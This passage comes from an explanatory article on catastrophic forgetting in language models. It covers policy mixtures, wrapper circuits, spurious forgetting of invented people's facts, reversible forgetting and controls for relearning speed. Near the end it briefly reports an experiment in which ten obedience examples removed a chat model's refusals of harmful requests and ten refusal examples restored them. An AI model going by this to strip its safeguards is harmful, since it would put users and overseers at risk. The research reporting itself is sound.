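where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. (These are shares of the mixture, not the weights inside the network.) Suppose the first policy works through mathematics problems and gets 80% of them right, while the second dashes off a short reply and gets none right. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the model scores 72%. If fine-tuning changes the shares to 0.1 and 0.9, it scores 8%. Yet neither policy has changed, and whenever the model uses the first one it still gets 80% right.

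A different prompt can help because the shares depend on the prompt. In this example, fine-tuning changed the odds in favour of the first policy from 9:1 to 1:9, a factor of 81. Suppose the odds on another prompt were originally 999:1. The same change would make them 999:81, so the model would use the first policy 92.5% of the time and score 74%. If fine-tuning affects unfamiliar prompts less, as the overlap argument suggests, the score would be higher.

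In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a mixture by fine-tuning a small Gemma 3 model on multiple-choice science questions answered by two characters. Alice answered correctly when the prompt was labelled "Distribution: A" and refused when it was labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Each character began by giving its name, so the name showed which policy was active. After this training, the model chose each name about half the time.

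The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that a change in the mixture's proportions can look like complete forgetting. It doesn't show how often ordinary forgetting works this way, because the researchers had created the mixture themselves.

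An apparent loss can also come from a change in how a model expresses what it knows. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, found that common-sense scores fell by 3 percentage points in all 12 fine-tuned versions. A suitable control showed that the drop reflected how the models expressed common sense in long answers.

Researchers can use a function vector to follow the inferred task inside a network. This vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes tracking it before and after a model learns something new.

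### A thin layer over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for the old skill inside small transformers in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They taught a network to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing skill a "wrapper".

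After this fine-tuning, the network did badly when asked to count a's. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, it could count a's again but got worse at the new task. A linear classifier could still determine the number of a's from the network's internal state. Both results were clearest when the fine-tuning used a low learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, the classifier sometimes did worse, so the larger steps may have damaged the skill itself.

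### Facts about invented people

Arbitrary facts are easier to isolate than skills such as counting, which are hard to separate from related skills. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people and gave each a random birthday, birth city, university, major and employer, along with the employer's city. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

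Within 150 steps of this last training, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained them on questions about half of the original people, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps, and still 96% for those taken at the end. The retraining could teach the model how to answer such questions again, but it didn't include the answers for the people in the test. A guess at a birth city, for instance, would be right once in 200 tries.

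Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a given task. They write performance as the sum of alignment and knowledge. A product would fit their results better, because a model that lacks either one fails.

The paper attributes the forgetting mainly to the bottom layers, including the embeddings that turn tokens into activations. In the first 150 steps, the weights moved within nearly the same set of directions as when the model had first learned to answer questions. Later steps moved them in quite different directions, especially in the bottom layers. Freezing the bottom layers raised the final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, with almost no drop on the new ones. The bottom layers therefore seem to matter, but freezing them prevented only a little over a third of the forgetting.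 Keeping 20% of the old questions in the training data worked much better, with an accuracy of 77%.

The best number of layers to freeze also depended on the task. When Llama-3-8B was trained on a series of new facts, freezing one layer after the first set of facts raised its score from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

### Forgetting that reverses by itself

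Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return while a model is still training only on new ones. They also used invented people, but split the possible answers to each question in half. For example, one group of people might come from one set of cities and a second group from another. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second set. The model's recall of facts about the first group collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

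The collapse happens because questions about people's home cities look alike, so training on the new people raises the scores of the second set of cities for everyone. Suppose the right answer for one of the earlier people is Boston, with a score of 5. The next-best city in Boston's set scores 2, and the best in the second set scores 1. If training adds 6 to every city in the second set, the best of them now scores 7 and the model gives a wrong answer. Boston still has the highest score in its own set, so if the addition later shrinks to 3, Boston ranks first again, by 5 to 4.

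The addition shrinks because of normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal state to a fixed length before computing the scores. Because the length is fixed, a large addition shared by every person shrinks the part that identifies each individual. This does no harm at first, because the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned their answers, the shared addition interferes with them, so training reduces it. In a simplified network without normalisation, the old facts never returned. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from a transformer's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

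They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on real facts it already knew. When the model was trained on invented people with random employers and cities, its recall of the old facts showed the same collapse and partial recovery. When it was trained on real products and their manufacturers, that recall never recovered. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not reverse it.

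Those facts were mostly still in the model. The researchers took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its strongest singular direction. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model also lost some of the new facts, but the edit did more than undo part of the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones.

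A higher learning rate deepened the collapse in the transformer trained on data about invented people. Some of the damage from a higher learning rate may therefore be reversible.

### Ten to forty examples

The 2026 experiments on ignored flags support this. High learning rates in those experiments often damaged Qwen's performance on olympiad mathematics. One of the damaged models had learned to mention elephants even when the flag called for cats. The researchers trained it on olympiad problems for ten steps, with four solutions per step. It recovered most of its mathematical performance and largely kept its habit of mentioning elephants. In other runs, as few as ten examples were often enough. The solutions came from either the model before the damage or a weaker model. The researchers concluded that high learning rates had suppressed the mathematical ability only shallowly.

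The mixture offers a reason why so few examples might be enough. Barzdukas and colleagues compute the shares from adjustable scores, as a language model computes token probabilities. Suppose the useful policy has a share of 0.1, and the model is trained on an answer that only this policy would give. This raises the policy's score by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 times the learning rate. Under reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for the useful policy and zero for the other, the average increase would be only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the learning rate, because the model seldom uses the useful policy. A few worked examples can therefore change the shares quickly if the policy itself is intact.

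The elephants don't show that the model had lost the ability to obey the flag. The olympiad examples contained no flags, so they didn't train the model to start obeying flags again.

### A model that never had the skill

Fast relearning can also come from related skills. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Italian quickly without ever having known it. Forty solutions are far too few to teach olympiad mathematics from scratch, but the damaged model still had most of its other abilities. It might have lost only the habit of long, careful reasoning, and the examples might have retaught it.

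The control is a model that has the same related skills but never had the skill in question. If it learns just as fast from the same examples, fast relearning is not evidence that anything was stored. Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition experiment had a similar control, because the network relearned the ones alongside the threes, which it had never seen.

Jain and colleagues used two such controls. In the counting task, the control was a network that had originally learned to count b's and was now learning to count a's. It needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, even at the higher learning rate. The fine-tuned networks that had once counted a's needed between 100 and 1,000 steps when their original training had included plenty of b's, and about 3,000 when it had included few. Even the slowest were faster than the control, so related counting skills can't explain all of their advantage.

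Jain and colleagues also trained models to write simple English stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The second control was a model whose original training included no twists. Most of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31–69% of their stories before relearning, so the fairest comparison is with the two that started at the same level as the control.

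| Model | Stories with twists before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twists removed at the higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed at the lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both fine-tuned models relearned twists faster. But nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each is based on only about 16 stories. If so, the differences after 30 steps could easily be due to chance. The training loss, which is better evidence, fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control models never reached.

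The olympiad experiments had no control of this kind. Neither did another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which ten training examples that encouraged total obedience reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal of harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training on ten example refusals then brought the rate back to about 99%. But refusing is easy to learn, so ten examples might have had the same effect on a model that had never refused anything.

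Their experiment with invented people is much less vulnerable to this problem, because no related skill could supply an invented person's birthday. The researchers also ran the recovery procedure on copies saved during the original training, which gives a partial comparison with models that had not yet learned all the facts. Methods that restore behaviour without further training, such as using a new prompt or removing one direction from a weight update, also avoid the problem because they give the model no examples to learn from. Deleting neurons is nearly as safe, although Jain and colleagues chose the neurons by their effect on the old task.

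### What does not return

Some knowledge really does disappear. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, each old fact slowly drifted towards the answers of the new facts it most resembled, and subtracting the shared shift could not undo this. In their simplified network, this drift caused most of the damage to old facts whose answers came from the same set as the new facts' answers, so subtracting the shift barely helped. Limited capacity can also make forgetting permanent. *Forgetting in Language Models* concludes that a model needs enough spare capacity to learn new material without losing the old, though most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million weights.

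Luo and colleagues used relearning speed to track the change from suppressing a behaviour to erasing it. Fine-tuning had stopped their small transformers from producing half the expansions in a multi-level artificial grammar. After moderate fine-tuning, the networks relearned the missing expansions at levels 2 to 4 much faster than an untrained network learned them. After very long fine-tuning, they no longer relearned them any faster.

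An untrained network is a weak control because it also lacks the related skills that the fine-tuned networks had kept. A network trained only on the surviving expansions would be a better control. But the fine-tuned networks were still being trained on those expansions throughout, so if related skills had produced the whole advantage, it should have lasted. The advantage disappeared, which suggests that something specific to the missing expansions had decayed, although longer fine-tuning also suppressed them more deeply and so left more suppression to reverse.

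Slow relearning can be misleading too. At the lowest level of the grammar, an untrained network learned the rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned networks always took longer, even after little fine-tuning. They first had to undo the suppression, so their slowness does not show that the rules had been erased.
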